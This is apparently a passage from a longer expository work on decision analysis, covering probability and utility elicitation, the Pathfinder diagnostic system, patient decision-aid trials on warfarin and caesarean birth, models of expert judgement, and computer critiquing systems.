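Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a finding than how likely the disease is once they have seen the finding. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) credited the decision analyst Max Henrion with the explanation that the first probability is fairly stable, whereas the second also depends on how common the disease is and how common the other diseases that could cause the finding are. An analyst can therefore ask for the easier probability and calculate the other with Bayes' theorem, the rule used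 to calculate the crew's 0.2 probability of a fault.

Psychologists have found several systematic errors in the answers. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tried to reproduce some of them with people attending his courses. About 180 participants judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half of them gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million and then the probability that it exceeded 2 million, and the other half answered in the opposite order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. This error is called anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. The participants were not a random sample, but O'Hagan found the same pattern in all ten courses, except on one question in one course.

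The way possibilities are listed can also distort probabilities. O'Hagan described a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group divided the probability among seven categories of cause. The other group saw the first three of those categories plus "all other problems", and gave the three named causes higher probabilities than the first group did. People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. An analyst who draws an influence diagram with three named engine faults and a category labelled "other" risks the same distortion, so the structure of the model can change the probabilities that go into it.

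Experts also tend to be overconfident. When people give a range that they are 95% sure contains the true value, the range may contain it as little as 65% of the time. O'Hagan suspected that this is partly an artefact, because researchers tend to choose questions with surprising answers. He also found a simpler cause when he asked participants for an upper limit on the time of a taxi ride to Heathrow. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked them to be 95% confident or "almost sure". They seemed to be giving a time that would very probably be enough, without attaching a particular percentage to it.

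Formal protocols are designed to counter these errors. In SHELF, which O'Hagan used in his case study, experts review the evidence together before giving any numbers, so that they rely less on whatever comes to mind. They then set a plausible range before making a central estimate, because an early best guess would act as an anchor. In Cooke's protocol, experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the facilitator already knows, and a formula combines their separate judgements, giving more weight to experts who did well on those questions. In SHELF, the experts instead discuss their differences and settle on a joint judgement. Discussion lets people share what they know, but a senior or forceful member can dominate it, and the search for agreement can make the group overconfident.

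O'Hagan also asked whose probability results from combining experts' answers. A formula that averages three engineers' answers may produce a figure that none of them believes. In that case, an operator who wants to know why the model's probability is 0.2 can inspect the formula and the three answers, but no engineer holds that view and can defend it.

### Asking for a utility

Analysts have to infer utilities from people's choices, because there are no true values to look up in a reference book. For example, a patient may have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Drugs such as warfarin reduce this risk by stopping blood from clotting, but they can also cause serious bleeding. To advise him, an analyst needs to know how he rates a disabling stroke on a scale from 0 (immediate death) to 1 (good health).

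In a standard gamble, the analyst asks him to imagine living with the effects of the stroke, and offers an imaginary treatment that would restore his health with probability p and otherwise kill him immediately. He would take it at p = 0.99 and refuse it at p = 0.5. The analyst narrows the range until the two options seem equally good to him, which happens at p = 0.8. The treatment then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so life after the stroke also has a utility of 0.8.

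Suppose warfarin would lower his chance of a stroke from 10% to 4%, but the bleeding risk and regular blood tests would lower his utility by 0.006. A stroke would lower it by 0.2, so avoiding six percentage points of risk is worth 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012. That is twice the loss from taking the drug, so he should take it. Another patient with the same risks gives life after a stroke a utility of 0.95. Her benefit is 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, half the loss from taking the drug, so she should not take it. The advice changes when the utility of life after a stroke is 0.9.

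Baker and Robinson (2004), in *Responses to standard gambles*, asked people to think aloud while answering such questions about stroke, heart disease and blood-pressure drugs. Most considered the trade-offs carefully and reached a genuine point of indifference. But some redefined the gamble by bringing in outside information, so the probabilities no longer described the choice they had in mind. Many also thought about the effect on other people. If a man refuses any risk of death because his wife depends on him, his answer will make it seem to the analyst that he considers a stroke minor.

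Many people also give extra weight to certainty. If a patient demands a 95% chance of success mainly because he dislikes gambling with his life, the method will understate how much he dreads a stroke, and the model may produce a wrong recommendation against warfarin. Analysts can check for this by offering a choice between two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing, by approaching the point of indifference from both ends, or by telling the person what the answer implies and asking whether it seems right.

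Trade-off methods avoid the gamble with death. In a time trade-off, the patient says how many healthy years he considers as good as ten years with the effects of a stroke. If he says eight, the utility is 0.8, although the answer also reflects how he feels about the distant future. In a probability trade-off, the interviewer varies the benefit of a drug until the patient would no longer take it. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a protocol for such interviews, has the interviewer describe strokes, bleeding, inconvenience and cost with illustrated boards. A probability trade-off finds the patient's threshold for one decision directly, but it does not give a separate utility for a stroke that an analyst could reuse in another decision.

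When outcomes differ in several respects, analysts often score each one separately and add up the weighted scores. If a treatment scores 100 for length of life and 0 for comfort, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, its total is 70. Another treatment that scores 40 and 100 gets 58. A common mistake is to weight length of life by its general importance. If the two treatments differ by only a week of life, that weight should be small. Analysts usually correct this by asking about the actual swing, in this case whether the patient would rather gain the extra week or the extra comfort. Adding the scores also assumes that the value of comfort does not depend on how long the patient lives, an assumption that analysts should check.

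### Pathfinder: 13,736 answers from one expert

Questioning at this scale first looked impractical for large systems. The best-documented attempt to show that it could work is Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases that researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983. More than 60 diseases can invade a lymph node, and general pathologists often confuse them. Heckerman and colleagues cited a review of nearly 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

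A pathologist using Pathfinder enters the features visible under the microscope and gets back a list of diseases with their probabilities. The program then suggests what to look for next by calculating the value of information for each remaining feature. To keep the computation manageable, it calculates as if the pathologist will make only one more observation before the diagnosis, and it recalculates after each observation.

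The team's first version used if–then rules and frustrated the expert, Bharat Nathwani, with irrelevant questions. The team also found that specialists disagreed about what the words in the questions meant. One called a certain type of cell "rare" if there were one to five in a given area, while another allowed up to ten, so four specialists had to agree on definitions before anyone could attach numbers to them. A later version used a non-probabilistic scheme to combine evidence. When the researchers switched it to probabilities without telling Nathwani, he remarked excitedly that the diagnoses had improved.

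That early probabilistic version assumed that once the disease is known, observing one feature doesn't change the probability of another. This is false for lymph nodes. In some diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the disease has damaged the channels between them. In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the simple version with one that represented such dependencies.

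| | Simple version | Version with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities from the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Approximate time to build | 48 hours | 85 hours |

The expert had to answer fewer questions for the richer model because Heckerman had devised a way to group diseases that share the same probabilities for a feature, which let the computer derive the other 61,118 numbers. Nathwani could not draw the whole network of dependencies at once. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) describes how he compared pairs of diseases that pathologists often confuse, drew a small network of the features that distinguish each pair, and used a program to join these networks. Building the network took 35 of the 85 hours. Assessing the probabilities took another 39, or about ten seconds for each one he supplied,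 which left no time for a reference bet on every number.

To compare the versions, a pathologist who did not specialise in lymph nodes entered the features of 53 cases into both. Nathwani then rated the two lists of probabilities for each case without knowing which version had produced each list. The version with dependencies averaged 8.9 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for the simple one.

Heckerman and Nathwani examined the cases with the largest differences to find the reasons for them. The richer version did clearly better in 12, and representing dependencies had helped in eight of those. The pathologist had entered features that depended on each other in only three of the eight. In the other five, the gain came from extending the conversation during the questioning. Nathwani gave better probabilities when he judged the colour of a cell's contents separately for each type of cell than when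 he had to average over the types in his head.

Some errors remained despite this care. Nathwani had said that certain cell clusters never appear in most of the diseases. During an earlier evaluation he saw them where he did not expect them, then watched for them in his daily work for a year and revised his figures. In another case, the team changed a probability from zero but forgot to assess the numbers that depended on it, which made the richer version perform worse than the simple one.

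### Micromorts and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

Ratings out of ten do not show whether a better diagnosis is worth 40 more hours of work, so the team needed a utility for every combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist reports. Sixty diseases give about 3,600 combinations. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced this to 1,296. Breaking the outcomes into parts, such as the harm of delayed treatment or of unnecessary antibiotics, removed more than 80% of those. Assessing the utilities still took about 60 hours.

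A single scale had to cover outcomes ranging from taking antibiotics unnecessarily to dying of an untreated cancer. For serious errors, Nathwani answered a standard gamble. He imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and that a pathologist had mistaken it for mononucleosis, a mild infection. He then imagined being offered a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and gave the risk of death at which he would be indifferent to taking it. For minor errors, he said how much he would pay to avoid them.

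The micromort, a unit devised by Ronald Howard, linked the two sets of answers. It is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. Nathwani's answers about paying to avoid risks of death implied a value of $20 million for his life, or $20 per micromort. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome was equivalent to 5 micromorts and had a utility of 0.999995. The exchange rate holds only for small risks, so accepting $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death does not imply accepting $10 million for certain death.

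Heckerman and Nathwani then calculated the inferential loss, which is how much worse off a patient would be with Pathfinder's diagnosis than with the one implied by a gold standard, the best available probabilities for that case:

inferential loss = EU(gold-standard diagnosis) − EU(Pathfinder's diagnosis)

Both expected utilities use the gold-standard probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that missing a serious disease has a disutility of 40,000 micromorts and treating a mild one as serious has a disutility of 10,000. The gold standard puts the probability of the serious disease at 0.3. Diagnosing the mild disease then has an expected disutility of 12,000 micromorts, and diagnosing the serious one has an expected disutility of 7,000. If Pathfinder gives the serious disease a probability of 0.1, this would lead to the mild diagnosis and an inferential loss of 5,000 micromorts. A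 probability of 0.25 would lead to the serious diagnosis and no loss, even though it is slightly off.

The diagnosis implied by Pathfinder's probabilities matched the gold standard in 50 of the 53 cases with the richer version and 47 with the simple one. The average loss was 16 micromorts with the richer version and 340 with the simple one. At $20 per micromort, Heckerman and Nathwani valued the improvement at about $6,000 per patient, so the extra work would pay for itself after three cases.

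That estimate depends on very few patients. The simple version had a loss in only six cases, and the published average and standard deviation imply that one of them accounted for nearly half or more of its total loss. Differences this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The calculation also assumed that a pathologist would never overrule the program.

The gold standard also limits the results. It consisted of Nathwani's own probabilities for the diseases, which he gave after reading the features another pathologist had entered. Pathfinder was not compared with the disease each patient actually had, because that pathologist misread or missed some features, and an earlier study had shown that such mistakes hid any difference between the versions. Specialists could not have entered the features instead, because they tend to recognise a disease at once and then report the features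 that confirm it.

Under that rule, Nathwani's loss is zero in every case. Even if Pathfinder combined the evidence correctly in one of the three mismatched cases and Nathwani's first impression was wrong, the study would have counted a loss for Pathfinder. Heckerman and Nathwani argued that, since the system could not score better than the expert, its small average loss was "strong evidence" that it was at least as accurate as he was. This claim is too strong, because fifty-three cases are too few to infer equality from the lack of a clear difference, and agreement with Nathwani does not show that a diagnosis was correct. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a computer could combine thousands of his separate answers into nearly the same diagnoses he would reach from the whole list.

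### Whose utilities belong in the model

Nathwani also supplied the utilities, and better elicitation cannot settle whose preferences they should represent. A specialist may want to distinguish two diseases with identical treatments because doing so helps research, and he may worry that a mistake will embarrass him or get him sued. Heckerman and colleagues held that a pathologist only provides information and that the utilities should be the patient's. Nathwani tried to set aside his professional concerns by imagining that he had each disease himself.

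Even so, the result described one unusually well-informed patient. Suppose a pathologist puts the probability of mononucleosis at 0.9 and of Hodgkin's disease at 0.1. Waiting could deprive a patient with Hodgkin's disease of the best chance of a cure, while treating at once could make a patient with mononucleosis sterile unnecessarily. Two patients might reasonably choose differently, and perhaps neither would value a small risk to life at $20 per micromort.

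Heckerman and colleagues found that changing from one patient's utilities to another's could significantly change the recommended diagnosis, so they did not let Pathfinder recommend one. It showed the probabilities and left the doctors and the patient to weigh the outcomes. It could still recommend what to look at next, because those suggestions hardly depended on the utilities. In an informal check, the suggestions were often similar when the team replaced all of Nathwani's utilities with a crude rule that treated a diagnosis as an error only if it confused a benign disease with a malignant one. Leaving users to weigh the outcomes would not have suited Vista, whose users had seconds to act and needed a ranking of actions.

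Evidence from atrial fibrillation suggests that doctors' utilities are an unreliable substitute for patients' own. *Patients' perspectives on taking warfarin* cites research by Man-Son-Hing and colleagues showing that patients often consider the drug worthwhile for a considerably smaller benefit than clinicians do. A model that used a doctor's utilities would therefore have recommended against warfarin for some patients who wanted it. The paper also cites a study by Protheroe and colleagues in which decision analyses based on patients' own preferences often differed from treatment guidelines.

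### The trial that dropped its standard gamble

If the utilities should be the patient's, someone has to elicit them in an ordinary clinic. The second Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment Study (DARTS II) set out to test whether this could be done with patients over 60 in northeast England who had atrial fibrillation. According to its entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), the investigators planned to compare three groups: one using a full "explicit" computer tool, one using a shorter "implicit" version, and one receiving advice based on paper guidelines. The explicit tool included a standard gamble.

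The investigators stopped the explicit arm in October 2003. Researchers working alongside the trial had observed consultations and interviewed participants, 30 people in all, and found that the standard gamble confused them. They concluded that the answers were unlikely to be valid measures of what the patients valued. A model would still have calculated a recommendation from those answers. The finding concerns one version of the exercise with older patients, so it does not show that a standard gamble can never work. Nathwani answered hundreds of similar questions, but he was a specialist who knew the outcomes well and had 60 hours.

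*A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reported on the 109 patients in the two remaining groups. Those who used the shorter tool with a doctor felt slightly less conflicted about their decision than those who received guideline advice. Their treatment choices differed much more. Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of 16 in the decision-aid group started it, compared with 15 of 16 in the guidelines group.

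Thomson and colleagues pointed out that the aid had reduced the use of an effective treatment, with possible consequences for patients' health. These patients may have understood the risks and cared more about avoiding warfarin than the guidelines assumed, although Man-Son-Hing's research suggests the opposite. The tool may instead have made a stroke seem less likely than it was. A valid measure of each patient's utilities would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study arm meant to collect one had closed.

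*Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy* notes that doctors now have newer anticoagulants and validated scores for predicting risk, so the warfarin figures are a poor guide to current care. Researchers are still looking for a workable way to ask patients about their values. In *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention*, Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues (2025) studied an online exercise for people aged 45 to 64, because guidelines do not settle what patients at borderline risk should do.

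### Reporting a preference or constructing one

A patient may give unstable answers out of confusion, but also because they have never thought about life after a stroke and have no utility for it until an analyst asks. Many psychologists believe that people often construct their preferences on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent.

The classic evidence comes from a 1971 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used a pair of bets, one with a high chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. People tended to choose the bet they were more likely to win but offer more money for the one with the larger prize. No single set of utilities can reproduce both answers. The theorem that lets a model represent preferences with a utility function requires a consistent ranking, and here the ranking depends on whether people choose between the bets or price them.

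People who are good with numbers can still value bets inconsistently. In *The loss-bet paradox*, Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2019) asked accountants, actuaries and members of the public to rate bets. People who see only a bet with a small possible loss tend to rate it as more attractive than others rate the same bet without the loss, even though the loss makes the bet worse. One explanation is that a loss of a few cents makes a prize of a few dollars look good. Highly numerate people were more likely to make this error than less numerate ones. An analyst also cannot measure a person's attitude to risk once and reuse it because, as the economist Michael Woodford noted, the same experimental subjects can avoid risk in some choices and seek it in others.

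These experiments used unfamiliar bets with little at stake, so they do not show that people lack firm preferences about everything. Most people would rather keep their sight than lose it, however an analyst words the question. Baker and Robinson's respondents talked through their gambles and mostly arrived at values they had thought about at length. A preference can be constructed and still be carefully considered, although having to give reasons may change the choice.

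If a patient has a stable utility, elicitation measures it. Repeated answers should cluster around it, a second method should give roughly the same figure, and the model can be said to recommend what the patient already wants. If the patient constructs the utility during the interview, no earlier figure exists to check the answer against. The model's advice can then be said only to follow from a judgement the patient made under particular conditions and still accepts after seeing what it implies.

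An analyst can often avoid deciding which of these is true by asking in more than one way and checking the answers against the point where the advice changes. In the warfarin example, that point was a utility of 0.9. If a patient's standard gamble gives 0.8 and his time trade-off gives 0.85, both answers favor warfarin, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If the time trade-off gives 0.95 instead, only the standard gamble favors warfarin. Averaging the two would give 0.875, which favors the drug, but it would hide from the patient that he has not yet made up his mind about strokes.

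## How a machine checks a person's judgement

When a patient's standard gamble favours warfarin but their time trade-off does not, they will learn this only if somebody compares the two answers. Computers are well suited to such comparisons, but which ones a computer can make depends on the information it has about the decision and the person. Researchers have tried four main approaches.

| Check | What the machine needs | What the person gets |
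|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A decision model, the person's own numbers and their choice | The numbers that the choice implies |
| Model of the judge | Many past judgements by the same person, with the measurements behind them | The answer this person would usually give |
| Critiquing | The person's work so far, and rules for recognising mistakes | A warning when a step looks wrong |
| Advice from stated values | The probabilities of the outcomes and the person's ratings of them | The option with the highest expected utility |

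### What a choice implies

An engineer might accept every number in the engine-burn example and still stop the burn. The model scores continuing at 80 and stopping at 70, so stopping does not follow from the numbers. A machine can work out how the numbers would have to change to justify it. If the utilities are right, the engineer's choice implies that the probability of a fault is above 0.3. If the probability of 0.2 is right, the choice implies that stopping is worth more than 80.

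The engineer may reply that this warning light is nearly always right, which is a claim about probability that maintenance records could settle. Or the engineer may say that losing the engine would be far worse than the crew assumed. This is a claim about utilities, which maintenance records can't settle. Losing the engine is the zero of the scale, so making it worse raises the value of stopping. If the loss were twice as far below a perfect burn as the crew thought, stopping would be worth 85 on the new scale and the engineer would be right to stop.

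The check locates the disagreement but does not show who is right. An engineer who puts the probability at 0.35 and stops and one who puts it at 0.2 and continues are both coherent. An engineer who believed that every past warning light had been genuine would also pass. The check also depends on the reason for stopping being expressible in the model's terms. If the engineer suspects that the sensor is stuck, or refuses to risk an engine, the implied 0.3 is not the engineer's actual belief.

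A machine can check probabilities against each other in the same way. The crew's 0.2 probability of a fault came from a 5% chance of a fault before the burn, a light that comes on in 95% of faults, and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Suppose the engineer accepts those three numbers but, looking at the lit light, puts the probability of a fault at 0.6. The four numbers cannot all be right. To keep the 0.6, the engineer would have to believe that the false-alarm rate is about 3%, or that the chance of a fault before the burn was 24%. Many people will prefer to give up the 0.6, but some will realise that they never believed the 20% false-alarm rate.

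Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* that a machine whose judgement differs from a person's should explain why the person is wrong, for example by naming the bias, the missing information or the relationship the person overlooked. A coherence check cannot do this, because the arithmetic is the same whether an estimate of 0.6 comes from neglecting how rare faults are or from having watched this particular light for ten years. Xiong, Fan and colleagues also assume that the machine's model is correct, which may be what the person disputes.

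### A model of the judge

The National Research Council committee distinguished decision analysis from attempts to predict or mimic people's intuitive decisions. But psychologists studying expert judgement found that a machine mimicking an expert can sometimes do better than the expert.

The method needs a set of cases that one person has already judged from the same measurements, such as the test scores of several hundred patients. A regression finds the weights on those scores that best reproduce the person's judgements, and it does not require data on which patients were really ill. The weighted sum is then a model of that judge and can score new patients.

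Such a model can beat the judge even though it contains nothing except the judge's own habits. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained why. A clinician "has his days", and boredom, fatigue and distraction lead him to judge the same case differently on different occasions. These variations can only lower accuracy, and the regression averages them out. But if the clinician has correctly noticed that two scores matter only when both are high, the regression will miss this because it is a simple weighted sum.

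An equation from earlier research on judgement shows which effect is larger:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the truth. R_s is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, so it falls when the judge is inconsistent. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and it is high if the judge gives the scores roughly the right relative importance. C measures what the judge gets right that no weighted sum would.

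The model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no insight beyond its weights, so its own correlation with the truth is just G × R_e. Subtracting the judge's correlation gives the model's advantage:

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Goldberg applied this to 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. All 861 patients had a clear diagnosis. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Removing the inconsistency therefore added 0.072 to the correlation with the true diagnosis and losing the extra insight subtracted 0.046, so the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.31. The models still did better than the psychologists when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on the rest.

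This gain is small, and other methods produced larger ones. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so modelling lost more accuracy than it gained. A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Goldberg proposed modelling the judge only where nobody has reliable records of how past cases turned out.

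The exact weights often matter little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared ways of predicting how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones. A formula combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Its correlation was 0.38 when the weights were fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest, and 0.48 when the three measures were weighted equally. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, compared with 111 for the formulas. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes thought they might need 15 or 20 cases for each measure to beat equal weights.

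Dawes knew of one published case in which models of people's judgement failed to beat the people themselves. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of their judgement classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled them and rebuilt the models, and 72% of the new models beat the officers they were based on. If a computer reported that a loan officer had departed from his usual judgement, he would probably not know that the message depended on how someone had rescaled the data.

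Later research has found an average gain at about the level Goldberg found or somewhat higher. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies, covering 52 tasks, of "bootstrapping", which means replacing judges with models of those judges. The models did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the mean gain in correlation was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero.

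Results varied by task. Models outperformed students guessing runners' marathon times by 0.16 to 0.24, but did no better than four people forecasting temperature and rainfall. In one study of estimating IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, clinicians and students beat their models by 0.14 to 0.19, while in another the models beat the clinicians by 0.05. Kaufmann and Wittmann also calculated an average gain of 0.23 from a subset of studies, using values corrected for measurement error and similar problems. These values came from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which argued that uncorrected studies understate what the models can do. The corrected average is about three times the uncorrected 0.07 and depends heavily on the correction, so the uncorrected figure is safer to plan with.

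In all of this research, the model replaced the human judge. A decision support system would more likely flag a clinician's rating as unusually high for a patient with these scores and leave the decision to the clinician. Whether that helps depends on how well clinicians can tell if an unusual rating is a mistake or an insight, which a comparison of correlations cannot show.

### Combining information by formula

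A machine can combine information by formula, without imitating anyone's judgement, when outcomes are on record or people can agree on a sensible rule. Researchers call this mechanical combination and contrast it with holistic combination, in which a person or committee forms an overall view of all the information.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples of job candidates and students who had both mechanical and clinical predictions. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what people went on to achieve.

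| What the predictions were about | Formula | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The difference for job performance is large by the standards of this field, and much larger than the gain from modelling a judge. This is because many of these formulas had weights fitted to actual outcomes, which corrected the judges' priorities as well as their inconsistency. In many of the studies, the experts knew the job and the organisation and had more information about the candidates than the formula used. That counts against the argument that people's knowledge of context makes up for their inconsistency.

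The evidence is less uniform than the table suggests. In the last row, the result for overall judgement is based on only 161 students. In one of that row's samples, with 38 students, faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Kuncel and colleagues also found that the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes when they adjusted most strictly for weights that fit one sample too closely.

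These findings partly support the 2014 committee's claim that taking decisions apart makes people's choices more consistent. People combine information inconsistently, and a fixed rule removes that inconsistency. But most of the rules in these studies were weighted sums of test scores and ratings, not decision models with probabilities and utilities. Kuncel and colleagues also reported that practitioners still use overall judgement more often, and prefer it.

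### Staying silent until something looks wrong

A critiquing system leaves the work to the person and comments only when it detects something wrong. In a technical report, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, described such systems as programs that take a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and return a critique. They suit open-ended work, where nobody could write down all the relevant knowledge, and users who are unwilling to hand over the decision.

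A critic can be useful with limited knowledge because recognising a bad step is often easier than finding the best one. To recommend an action during the engine burn, Vista needed probabilities for every fault it covered and utilities for every outcome. A critic with a single rule, that nobody should redirect fuel to an engine whose valve is stuck shut, could still prevent a serious mistake.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of a critic in a hospital laboratory task. Before a transfusion, medical technologists need to know which antibodies in a patient's blood might attack the donor's cells. They mix the patient's serum with sample cells of known types, see which samples react, and rule out antibodies one at a time. They can easily rule one out too early. AIDA followed the technologist's work on the screen and objected when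 a step did not fit the test results.

One group of technologists worked through four cases with the critic, and another worked without decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases. A difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million, so luck is an implausible explanation, but this probability does not measure how many errors the critic prevented. Guerlain and colleagues noted that few studies had evaluated critiquing. Because the comparison group had no help, the result does not show that a critic works better than a program that simply proposes an answer.

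Philip Smith, who also worked on AIDA, studied airline flight planning with Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997). Dispatchers and pilots rerouted flights around bad weather with different kinds of computer help. In a case where the computer's plan was poor, people who saw it at the start were more likely to choose it than people who had begun by sketching routes themselves. Everyone was free to reject the plan, but seeing it early seems to have affected how they examined the alternatives.

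A critic avoids this danger because it responds only after the person has taken a step. However, a technologist who has had several useful warnings may come to treat no warning as approval. If the program's rules do not cover a rare antibody, it will give no warning even when the technologist makes a mistake. The missing rule does not show on the screen, whereas an expert looking at an influence diagram can at least notice a missing circle.

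### Advice from a woman's own ratings

The most direct way to check a person's judgement with a decision model is to ask what they value, calculate which option best serves those values, and let them compare it with the one they had in mind. The DiAMOND trial did this with pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean section. These women can plan another caesarean or try for a vaginal birth, which may end in an emergency caesarean. British guidelines said their preferences should count in the decision.

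The trial randomly assigned 742 women from four maternity units in England and Scotland to three groups. One group had the usual care from midwives and obstetricians. The other two had usual care plus a session with a computer program, which a researcher brought to them on a laptop. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes what the programs did.

- The information program described what could happen to mother and baby under each kind of birth. It gave the probability of each outcome in numbers and pictures, and women could return to it online.
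- The decision-analysis program gave descriptions without the probabilities. The woman rated every outcome between 0 and 1 by marking a line on the screen. The program combined her ratings with the probabilities in a decision tree that she could not see, and printed a "preferred option".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the second program reached its advice. Suppose a woman rates a vaginal birth at 1, a planned caesarean at 0.8 and an emergency caesarean at 0.5, and the hidden tree gives an attempted vaginal birth a 70% chance of success. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the program recommends it over the planned caesarean. If she instead rated an emergency caesarean at 0.2, the attempt's expected utility would fall to 0.76 and the program would recommend the planned caesarean.

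The advice changes when the rating for an emergency caesarean is about 0.33. Neither woman could work this out, because it depends on the 70% chance of success, which her screen did not show. For the same reason, neither could object that her own chance was higher, perhaps because she had given birth vaginally before the caesarean. A mark on a line is also an uncertain guide to a woman's utilities, since she has not said what gamble she would accept to avoid an emergency caesarean.

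One of the two main outcomes in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean section* (Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues, 2007) was decisional conflict, a questionnaire score out of 100 for how unsure and uncomfortable people feel about a choice. Compared with usual care, the score was 6.2 points lower in the information group (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 8.7) and 4.0 points lower in the decision-analysis group (1.5 to 6.5). Under the protocol, differences of roughly 5 to 7.5 points counted as large enough to matter, so the average reduction was large enough in the information group but not in the decision-analysis group.

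The second result was how the women gave birth. In the decision-analysis group, 37% had a vaginal birth, compared with 30% with usual care. The information group's rate was similar to usual care. After adjustment, the odds of a vaginal birth were 1.42 times as high in the decision-analysis group as with usual care, but the confidence interval (0.94 to 2.14) included no effect. The investigators had planned the trial to detect odds ratios above 2. The trial gives limited support to Montgomery and colleagues' conclusion that the decision-analysis approach might substantially affect national rates of caesarean section.

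A rise in vaginal births would not show that women had made better decisions, because some might reasonably have preferred a planned caesarean. The investigators were not trying to promote one kind of birth. A test of whether the decision model works as a check would measure how often a woman's first inclination conflicted with her own ratings, and which of the two she changed after seeing the advice.

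In DiAMOND, women who could see the probabilities felt less conflicted than those who received a computed answer, but this is weak evidence that transparency helps more than calculation. The two intervals overlap widely, and the programs differed in several ways at once. Nobody received both the probabilities and the recommendation. *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making in women with pre-pregnancy morbidity* reviewed later trials with women in the same position, which compared an interactive program with a paper brochure in the United States and a booklet with usual care in New Zealand. Neither comparison could show the effect of providing the probabilities and a recommendation together.

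### Whether taking a judgement apart improves it

All this assumes that a person's judgement of the parts deserves more trust than their judgement of the whole. Merkhofer and colleagues admitted in their 1977 report that decision trees depended on such a belief. The research on formulas provides a partial test of this assumption, because people supplied the parts in many of those studies.

Dawes described a 1972 study in which Einhorn had expert doctors examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, code what they saw feature by feature, and then rate the overall severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall ratings did not predict survival time, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. The features the doctors had coded did predict it when combined in a regression. Dawes concluded that people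 are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining what they record.

Einhorn's regression took its weights from the patients' actual survival, an advantage that a decision analyst often lacks. Kaufmann and Wittmann included the same doctors in their analysis, but used models whose weights came from the doctors' own overall ratings, and found a gain of −0.01. Making the doctors more consistent did not help because they were consistently attending to the wrong things. Their observations were valuable, but the weight each deserved had to be learned from the outcomes.

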